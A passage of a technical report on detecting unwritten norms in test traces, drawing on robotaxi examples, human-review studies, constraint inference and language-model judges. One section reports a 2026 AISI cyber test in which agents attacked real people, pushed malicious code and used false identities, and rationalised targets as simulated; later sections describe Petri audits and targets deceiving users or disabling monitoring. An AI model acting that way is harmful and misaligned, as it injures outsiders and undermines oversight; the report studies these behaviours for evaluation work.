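The tests of BehAVExplor on Apollo's driving software give a rough idea of how much time clustering could save. With perfect clusters, a reader could watch about seven replays, one for each kind of violation in an average run, instead of all 63, or 89% fewer. This is an upper limit because the researchers identified the kinds by hand, and a program that uses only speeds and distances will group the violations differently.

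Crashes of ordinary programs are easier to cluster because each crash leaves a list of the functions that were running, and testers can group crashes by that list. A taxi that stops on a railway crossing leaves no such list. Suppose the program clusters traces by speed and gap, and one cluster contains 200 traces of a taxi stopped in a queue, ten of them on the rails. If the program picks one representative at random, the chance that it shows a stop on the rails is 5%. With five representatives, the chance of including at least one is about 23%. A program that picks the most typical trace will probably pick a stop at a red light every time. It would be safer to also show the reader some of the least typical traces in each cluster, though these may be unusual in ways unrelated to railways.

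### How much a reader misses

Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only one screen in 100 did.

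Only 4% of the robotaxi company's alarms are real, so its reader is closer to the second situation. If she misses 30% of the 40 real alarms, she finds 28. If she also objects to 2% of the 1,000 false ones, she adds 20 mistakes. A second reader with the same miss rate would raise the number found to about 36, but only if the two readers make their mistakes independently. If the replay tool doesn't draw the rails, both will miss the same stops.

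She also has to notice something she isn't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. None of the untrained people who tried the same task saw it, so expertise helped only slightly. An engineer who opens a replay to judge the taxi's distance from a cyclist could miss the rails in the same way, so it may be generous to assume that she notices them half the time.

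People also get worse at spotting rare events during long sessions. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their performance had already declined after the first half-hour, so seventeen hours of replays would need to be split into many short shifts.

### Fifty people and one pass criterion

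These experiments had a right answer. Whether a drive is acceptable is less clear, and people may disagree about it even after seeing the same thing. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues (2023) compared people's judgements with a common automatic check, which passes a simulated car if it stays in its lane.

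Fifty people took part, 37 of them from computer science. Each person watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting they saw a warm-up, a drive without obstacles and a drive with obstacles. They rated the safety of the last two from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe) and gave their reasons.

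People's ratings agreed modestly with the criterion. If we pick one rating of a passing drive and one of a failing drive at random, the passing drive has the higher rating about 66% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 50% by chance. The headset made no clear difference.

Obstacles changed how people judged failing drives, but the check gives the same result whether the car drifts onto empty grass or into a bin. By the same measure, failing drives without obstacles were rated safer than failing drives with them 71% of the time. Among passing drives the figure was 56%, which could be chance. One participant called a drive unsafe because the car left the road, but not "very unsafe", because nothing on the grass posed a threat.

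In a later round with CARLA, participants could control the car's speed with a keyboard, and they rated these drives as safer (60% by the same measure). Birchler and colleagues conclude that perceived safety depends on how much people can interact with the car. But participants used their control to stop at stop signs and slow down for a roundabout, so the drives may have been safer. They also did this round last, and one explained that he already knew where the car would go wrong. Birchler and colleagues also say that obstacles cause more discomfort when people have control, but their figures hardly differ (63% with control and 64% without).

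#### Norms in the comments

The reasons people gave are more useful than their ratings for finding unwritten constraints. In one CARLA drive with obstacles, the car was behind an erratic motorcyclist. Seven of the 50 participants complained about abrupt braking or jerky stopping and starting, and five said the car came too close to something or should have kept a greater distance. The lane criterion measures neither. One participant nearly stated a rule, that a car should stay further back if the driver in front keeps stopping abruptly.

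This is direct evidence that people state norms that a test leaves out when they see a drive that breaks them. It doesn't establish that the drives had passed, because the published comments don't give each drive's verdict. Some probably failed, since in many cases the car ended up on the kerb of the roundabout. Birchler and colleagues show two passing drives that they consider unsafe. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h. In the other, it crosses a red light, but they can't tell whether the light was already red when the car reached it, so a single picture isn't enough to decide the case.

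#### The same drive, five verdicts

The participants' ratings of one CARLA drive, without obstacles and seen from the driver's seat, cover the whole scale:

| Rating | Participants |
|---|---|
| Very safe | 5 |
| Safe | 6 |
| Neutral | 12 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| Very unsafe | 6 |

Some of this reflects what people noticed. Nine mentioned that the car ignored a stop sign or marking, while five wrote that it followed the rules. These accounts can't both be right about the same drive. Several people heard a crash at the roundabout but couldn't see what the car had hit. The simulator may not have produced exactly the same drive each time, and nobody asked participants to list violations, so we can't assume the other 41 missed the stop sign.

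Others noticed the same event but weighed it differently. One participant heard the car hit the edge of the roundabout and rated the drive neutral because nobody else was around. On the drive with the motorcyclist, one person blamed the car for braking hard, while another thought it responded well to the rider's abrupt stops.

These disagreements need different remedies. A better replay, with the stop signs marked and an outside camera at the roundabout, would settle what the car did. But to settle how hard a car may brake behind an erratic rider, the company would have to ask more people and perhaps make a rule of its own.

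### Judging by the outcome

Knowing how a run ended can also change a reader's judgment of what came before. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care given in a set of cases. Each case had two versions, identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

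This bias can make readers too lenient or too harsh towards the robotaxi. Every reader will condemn a stop on the rails if a train comes, but the same stop may look like ordinary queuing if the run ends before one does. A reader who has just seen a collision may also condemn a sensible manoeuvre because it came before the crash.

The company could stop each replay just before the outcome and ask readers to judge only the decision. But sometimes the outcome is itself the violation, like the dragging in the Cruise crash. Readers could instead give one verdict before seeing the ending and another afterwards, and the company could look closely at the cases where the two differ.

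### Pilots' objections become a cost

Aviation has a longer record of turning such reactions into requirements. Real pilots, unlike the simulated ones in the tests of ACAS X, may stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), describes how the older TCAS began issuing many needless alerts as traffic grew, especially near busy airports, and how hard it was to reduce them without making the system less safe.

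The developers of ACAS X judged it on pilot acceptance as well as safety. They counted alerts in encounters that posed no danger, alerts that demanded a large change in vertical speed, reversals (such as "climb" followed by "descend"), and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude. All of these can happen without a near-collision.

The designers then built some of these preferences into the optimisation that produces the system's decisions. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory each carries a smaller one. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 for an advisory. In a single decision with no other penalties, an advisory is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If pilots find the alerts excessive and the designers raise the advisory penalty to 2, the threshold becomes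 1 in 5,000. The penalty expresses the norm "don't bother us without good reason" as a number, and the designers have to decide how much risk it may add. Tuning this balance took 15 months.

They also needed pilots' reactions to real flights. In two major developmental tests, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which produced feedback on the alerts and exposed several performance problems. But engineers choose scripted encounters in advance, and safety limits how close the aircraft can get. In an operational evaluation, airline pilots use the system on ordinary flights with unscripted traffic. The evaluation of ACAS Xa, the version designed to replace TCAS on large aircraft, lasted nine months and covered the United States. According to Katz and colleagues, it showed that the developers needed to adjust the software that tracks other aircraft and change the logic for traffic alerts, which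 warn pilots of nearby aircraft without telling them to manoeuvre.

The evaluation came after years of simulation, formal analysis and scripted flights, so it is good evidence that ordinary use can expose problems that earlier testing misses. It doesn't show how many of those problems violated unstated norms, because acceptable alerting was an explicit aim by then and some of the changes may have corrected technical faults.

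Monitoring continues once a system is in service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a record of the instruction, and regulators and researchers collect these records to look for patterns. This helped the developers of ACAS X remove alerts that TCAS issued because its logic didn't suit the way controllers arrange traffic. But the records cover only instructions that the system gave, so they don't include cases where it should have warned a pilot and didn't.

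### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to read traces of a different kind. It was testing language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions. In this cybersecurity exercise, the agents had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

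According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

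Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines unsanctioned actions as those beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders. It explains that such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably without a rule for every case. The limit was missing from the instructions, but the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the project, covered part of it. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke those terms.

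General security monitoring flagged this behaviour when it detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody was searching for the behaviour, and the exercise's own measure of success would not have revealed it. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, saw what it had done and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts.

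One conspicuous run led people to read the rest, where they found further cases that had prompted no review at the time. The actions began on 25 July, and the alert came on the 28th. If every agent had kept to ordinary-looking traffic, the review might never have started, so this kind of review may miss less conspicuous cases. AISI has since decided to monitor such tests while they run and to audit past ones, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts.

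The count of 19 also depends on how reviewers divide an agent's activity. AISI says the cases came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents. It describes four main behaviours, which are more relevant than the 19 cases to how many rules are missing.

Agents' transcripts are also hard to triage because they include the model's reasoning, which may contain an excuse for its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A reader who accepted the excuse might classify the trace as an artefact of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat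 undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### When to stop reading

After 1,040 traces, the robotaxi company's reader may want to know whether the next hundred are worth her time. Marcel Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, suggested borrowing a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have yet to see in a forest. Let $n$ be the number of traces she has read and $f_1$ the number of kinds she has seen exactly once. The chance that the next trace shows a new kind is about

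$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If she has seen 13 kinds once each, this gives 13/1,040, or 1.25%.

This works because the next trace is in much the same position as one removed from the pile at random, provided that it comes from the same source and the traces are independent. The removed trace's kind is missing from the other 1,039 only if she has seen that kind exactly once. Thirteen traces meet this condition, so the chance of removing one is 13 in 1,040, or 1.25%. At that rate, she can expect a new kind about once in every 80 traces, or 80 minutes of replays.

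The estimate won't hold if she has read only cluster representatives, because the program chose them to differ from one another. It can also go wrong if an optimiser uses earlier results to choose later runs, since the next trace is then no longer drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A new kind of trace needn't be a failure, and most of the kinds she hasn't yet seen may be as harmless as the horse-drawn carriage.

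The result also depends on what she counts as a kind. A biologist can check a beetle against an agreed classification, but the reader of traces has to make up her own. The same 1,040 traces might give these results:

| How she labels a trace | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| What the taxi did | 0 | 0% |
| What it did and the apparent reason | 13 | 1.25% |
| What it did, the reason and the exact place | 208 | 20% |

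Under the first two schemes, a stop on the railway crossing is labelled "stopped" or "stopped behind a queue", kinds she has seen hundreds of times. She could watch dozens of stops on the crossing and would still estimate that she had seen nearly everything. The third scheme can separate the crossing from other places, but it also separates the bakery from the bus stop, and an estimate of 20% gives her no reason to stop reading. If a colleague then points out the rails, she has to add a label and go back through the pile, including the traces she has already marked as harmless.

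## Norms learned from human behaviour and from language models

The colleague who points out the rails already knows that nobody should stop on them. A program could learn this from records of what people do, or from a language model trained on what people have written. If either worked, recognising a bad trace would no longer depend on who reviewed it.

### Inferring a rule from a missed shortcut

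When people regularly give up an easy gain, there is often a rule against taking it. A driver who waits before a railway crossing gives up 20 metres of progress and may lose the space to another car. An observer who knew only that drivers want to get home would be puzzled by this until she guessed that stopping on the rails was forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The user supplies a model of the environment, a reward that describes what people want (such as a short route), and recordings of people who obey an unknown prohibition. The algorithm then looks for the prohibition that makes the recordings most likely.

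It assumes that people usually choose well, but not always. A path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has the probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed paths. A prohibition removes some paths from that sum, so every remaining path becomes more likely. The best prohibition therefore removes as much probability as possible without excluding a path that somebody took.

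Suppose three routes lead through a park. Crossing the lawn takes 2 minutes, the gravel path 3 and the path round the pond 4. If each minute reduces the reward by one unit, the model predicts that 67% of people will cross the lawn, 24% will take the gravel path and 9% will go round the pond. All ten people in the recordings took the gravel path.

| Forbidden | Probability that all ten take the gravel path |
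|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 1.3 million |
| The lawn | About 1 in 23 |
| The lawn and the pond path | Certain |

Assuming that the lawn is forbidden makes the recordings about 57,000 times as likely, which is strong evidence that people have a reason to keep off it. But assuming that the pond path is also forbidden makes the recordings 23 times as likely again, although nobody minds if people walk there. The ten people may have preferred the shorter path.

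Scobee and Sastry recognise that an algorithm allowed to forbid any combination of places and actions will always forbid everything that nobody did. They therefore add one simple prohibition at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a chosen threshold. With the threshold from their experiments, the algorithm would still forbid the pond path. More recordings would help, since somebody would eventually take that path.

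In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm found most of the hidden prohibitions from 100 recorded paths. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because paths to the bottom right-hand corner would rarely include that move even if it were allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the room, but it also marked three empty squares as forbidden.

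The algorithm doesn't distinguish norms from obstacles. One of the paper's examples treats a speed limit and an engine's limits as the same kind of constraint. For the robotaxi company, the output could list "never stop on the rails" beside "never drive through the bollard", and a person would have to pick out the norms.

The method also requires every recording to obey the rule. In the running example, human drivers stop on the crossing in 1 of 1,024 queues. If the company records 2,000 queues, there is an 86% chance that they include at least one such stop, and a single stop prevents the algorithm from learning the rule. The company could delete those recordings, but only if somebody already knew that they broke a rule. Common bad habits are a bigger problem, because few recordings may be free of them. If three in four drivers speed, the algorithm won't infer the speed limit from their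 driving.

Later work has refined the statistics. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that subtracts a penalty for each added prohibition. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability for each candidate constraint instead of returning one best guess. A reviewer could see, for example, that the ban on the lawn is nearly certain and the ban on the pond path is doubtful. Liu and colleagues test this on constraints they designed themselves, using demonstrations from programs they trained to act as experts. Their benchmark therefore measures whether a method can recover a rule that somebody was able to write down.

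### Preferences implicit in a room

People's past behaviour also affects their surroundings, so a program may not need recordings of it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. She forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the middle of the room. But the vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so she probably cares about it.

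Suppose an indifferent Alice would break the vase on one walk in ten. The probability that it is still intact after 20 walks is then $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If she is careful, the probability is close to 100%, so an intact vase is about eight times as likely as if she were indifferent.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes this comparison for many possible preferences at once. For each set of preferences $\theta$, it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

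$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

It then chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely, and the robot weighs them against its instructions.

In small simulated rooms, the robot walked round a vase and avoided stepping on a moving toy train. With no instructions, it began to pick apples because it had found some in a basket. A simpler method, which penalised any change to the room, made the robot break the train immediately so that the train would stay in place.

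The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from Alice's usual route. She would never have broken it, whatever her preferences, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked into it. When the researchers didn't give the algorithm Alice's starting position, it also included routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase. Shah and colleagues note that the method also can't find people's preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there.

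The robotaxi company could apply the same idea to a photograph of the five o'clock queue. The photograph would show cars bumper to bumper except for a gap at the rails, and a program with a model of how queues form could infer that drivers leave the gap on purpose. The program would need to be given the location of the rails, just as Shah and colleagues' algorithm needs hand-coded features and a known model of how the world works. The road equivalent of the far-away vase is waiting in a junction for a remote operator. Human drivers never do this, so old photographs contain no more evidence about it than recordings do.

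### Where a language model's verdict comes from

Language models learn from text in which people state norms, complain about violations and argue about exceptions, so they can judge some situations that no camera has recorded. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested language models on everyday norms that are mostly unwritten. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in Americans' average judgments of what is acceptable, and GPT-5's accounted for 91%. Nearly every person predicted the average less accurately than the models did.

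This is good evidence that models have absorbed many norms that their users never typed in. But the models' errors were systematic, so asking the same model again would not remove them. An average also hides disagreement. Reviewers rated one simulated drive anywhere from "very safe" to "very unsafe", and a model could predict their average rating perfectly without revealing that disagreement.

A language model can also write norms down as rules. Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, had Anthropic's model Claude write more than 1,000 driving rules. One slows the car in heavy rain, and another slows it where it can't see cross traffic. The researchers built about 100 into the CARLA simulator and left out those the simulator couldn't support, such as rules about sounding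 the horn. If the robotaxi company did this in a simulator without railway lines, it would have to drop a rule about railway crossings, however clear the rule was.

When a language model judges a trace, an engineer needs to know what the verdict is based on. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. It sorts the studies by source of authority, meaning what someone could cite to defend a verdict. This adds a new category, what the model learnt in training, to the older kinds of oracle.

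| Source of authority | Studies | Would it object to the stop on the rails? |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of intended behaviour | 35 | Only if the description mentions crossings |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 | No, because this is what the taxi does |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | If it knows the norm and can tell where the taxi is |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the occasion | 7 | If that person thinks of crossings |
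| A separate implementation | 5 | If the other system waits |
| An earlier version | 2 | If the earlier version waited |
| Crashes and malformed output | 0 | No |

(The zero partly reflects the scope of the review, since a program can detect a crash without a language model.)

Of the 83 studies, 42 reach a verdict without a written specification, but these give only limited support for automated recognition of unwritten norms. Seventeen of them treat the current code or its tests as correct, so they accept any fault already present. Only 14 rely mainly on the model's own knowledge, and only two of all 83 studies concern autonomous driving.

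Mughal and Bilal warn that an oracle with no support beyond the model's own knowledge "can be wrong with no signal that it is". An engineer can look up an article of the traffic code cited in a verdict, but if the only reason given is that a stop seems unsafe, she has to rely on her own judgement or ask somebody else. A model can also write a convincing reason for a wrong verdict, and in 44 of the studies, model output described behaviour that the software didn't have.

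The review also suggests that misses deserve more attention than false alarms. In 38 studies, researchers reported oracles too weak to catch faults they should have caught, and in 11 they reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. These counts don't measure how often the oracles made each error. Only 13 studies tested whether their oracles caught deliberately planted faults, so the true rate of misses is often unknown.

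### Is this driving reasonable?

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 studies and found that most used generative models to create, alter or interpret test scenarios.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company Nvidia, tested models as judges of driving. The researchers selected moments from recordings of human driving that scored badly on a standard set of seven written rules, which cover collisions, lanes, progress and comfort. They then asked people whether each driver had followed "reasonable driving practices" in the circumstances. For example, a driver who crosses a lane marking to get round an obstacle breaks a rule, but most people would accept it.

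The test set contained 1,083 two-second clips, and people had judged 23.3% of them unreasonable. Each score below is the percentage of times a judge ranks a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one, so 50 is chance.

| Judge | Trained on people's verdicts? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | No | 56.6 |
| The seven rules with fixed weights | No | 57.7 |
| An ordinary classifier | Yes | 58.4 |
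| DriveJudge | Yes | 78.9 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. Its verdicts were right for 76.7% of the clips at one setting, but a judge that approved every clip would have done equally well. A model that predicts social norms well evidently won't necessarily judge a drive well. The researchers note that such models are imprecise about positions and distances, which is probably one reason. Newer models may do better.

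DriveJudge, the researchers' own system, leaves the measuring to the written rules. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, decides which rules matter in the scene. If $s_m$ is how well the car obeyed rule $m$, $w_m$ the rule's fixed weight and $g_m$ its relevance according to the model, with $s_m$ and $g_m$ between 0 and 1, the final score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

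This works well for excusing a driver who goes round an obstacle, because the model can set the relevance of the lane-keeping rule to 0. But if a car obeys all seven rules perfectly, every $s_m$ is 1, so $S$ is 1 whatever relevance the model assigns to each rule. DriveJudge can therefore find unwritten permissions, but it can't penalise behaviour that all seven rules allow.

The test data have the same limitation. The researchers chose moments at which drivers had scored badly on the rules, so the experiment measures how well a judge recognises exceptions to the rules, not how well it would recognise a stop on the rails that satisfies every rule. A two-second clip of that stop would also look much like any other clip of a stationary car.

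If an engineer instead wrote "the taxi is standing on a railway crossing behind a van", a good language model would very probably flag a problem. But the engineer would already have picked out the detail that matters by mentioning the crossing. A system that writes descriptions automatically has to pick it out without her help, and if it wrote "the taxi is waiting in a queue", the model would not flag the problem.

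### Petri

The traces of a language model consist mostly of text, so a judge can read them without first interpreting a scene. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates much of the testing of such models:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try.
2. An auditor model plays the user and invents the files, tools and replies that the situation needs. It can go back and try another approach if the model under test, called the target, refuses.
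3. A judge model picks out important passages from the transcript and scores the whole on a list of dimensions.
4. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most interesting ones.

Some seeds are specific. In one, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and plants a memo saying that managers will shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments. The researcher wants to see whether the target disables its own monitoring before recommending such a treatment. Another seed tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows and to try to get the target to misbehave, without specifying how.

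Anthropic found that current models were not especially good at inventing scenarios and strategies from scratch, though they could turn one seed into many variants. Petri therefore still depends on people to decide roughly where to look. The first release came with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and introduced measures to make target models less likely to detect that they are being tested. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. IT Brief Australia reports that Anthropic has since given the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any single AI developer.

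In the first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Among other things, targets deceived users, interfered with oversight and disclosed supposed wrongdoing to outsiders. These were known concerns, and researchers had written seeds to look for such behaviour.

Two results came closer to discovering something that nobody had listed. Anthropic examined the disclosures and found that models sometimes tried to report explicitly harmless acts, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The models seemed to respond to stories told like accounts of wrongdoing, even when the stories contained none. People did much of the work here. They read the transcripts, identified four factors that might encourage disclosure and designed experiments to test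 them.

The second result is that the judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned although their written instructions said that the behaviour should not count. Anthropic treated this as a calibration problem and found that it helped to add dimensions such as "disappointing behavior", where a judge could record such behaviour separately. These judgements may be useful to anyone looking for unwritten constraints, because they are direct evidence that a judge can apply standards beyond those its user wrote, though some may simply be mistakes.

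### Is a list of dimensions a specification?

Petri's judge has 36 default dimensions, including "user deception" and "self-preservation", which users can edit. Because these dimensions are written down and the tool checks every transcript against them, they are part of a specification by this report's definition. A language model fills in far more detail than an STL monitor could, for instance by recognising a misleading half-truth as deception, but a transcript that scores high on "user deception" still breaks a written requirement.

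The list also has a dimension called "misaligned behavior", which Anthropic intended as a catch-all for anything concerning. If this counted as a complete requirement, no constraint would be unwritten, because any company could write "the taxi must do nothing objectionable" and claim to have covered everything, even though an engineer couldn't determine from that rule whether the taxi may stop on the rails.

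Mughal and Bilal define a specification as an explicit description of intended behaviour that people can inspect. If the description stays hidden in the model's weights, the verdict depends on the model's own knowledge. By this definition, most of Petri's list is a specification written in ordinary language, and the catch-all is an instruction to use judgement. A fixed list without a catch-all dimension would be as closed as any list of formulas, though its entries would be broader.

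Open-ended scoring dimensions are useful for flagging transcripts. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways of auditing models with hidden behaviours, used Petri to produce about 318 transcripts per target. A judge scored each transcript on how "concerning" it was and on "unprompted bizarre behavior", and the 50 with the highest combined scores went to an investigating agent. The second score measures surprise against the judge's own idea of normal behaviour, so it can miss a bad habit the judge considers ordinary.

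### Borrowed norms and shared gaps

A language model used as a judge can reveal a rule missing from a company's specification, even if people have already written that rule down elsewhere. For example, it may flag a car that stops on a railway crossing when the specification doesn't forbid this. Sceptics could object that the model discovers nothing, because its norms come from text that people wrote. It is true that the model may have this norm only because traffic codes, driving instructors and newspapers have said that cars shouldn't stop there, but the rule is still new to the specification.

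A more serious concern is that the judge and the system under test may lack the same norms. This matters most when both are language models trained on similar text. Suppose the robotaxi's planner is such a model and its traces contain 100 violations of unwritten constraints, 60 because the planner misjudged a distance and 40 because the norm was rare in its training data. A judge trained on similar data might miss 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 42 violations in all. If a second judge also missed 42, independently of the first, there would be only about 18 violations that both judges missed. But if the second judge has the same miss rate as the first in each group, there will be about 33.

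In Anthropic's trial, some model judges seemed slightly biased towards models from their own family. This is one reason to average the scores of judges from several developers, as Anthropic did, though those judges also learn from much of the same public text.

Other evidence suggests that a model can recognise violations it commits. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Mythos 5 could often say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, but it attacked anyway. Even a copy of the model might therefore have flagged those transcripts. This suggests that a judge from the same family is likely to be more useful when the model knows the norm it is breaking than when it doesn't.

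Withholding a requirement could measure how well a judge does, but the experiment needs a change when the judge is a language model. The robotaxi company can hide the rule about crossings from its engineers, but not from a model trained on the traffic code. A high score would show that the judge can apply a well-known norm to a trace. To test the judge on norms missing from its training data, the company would need rules that few people have written about, such as a neighbourhood's understanding that nobody parks outside the bakery before the morning delivery, and local people to check the answers.
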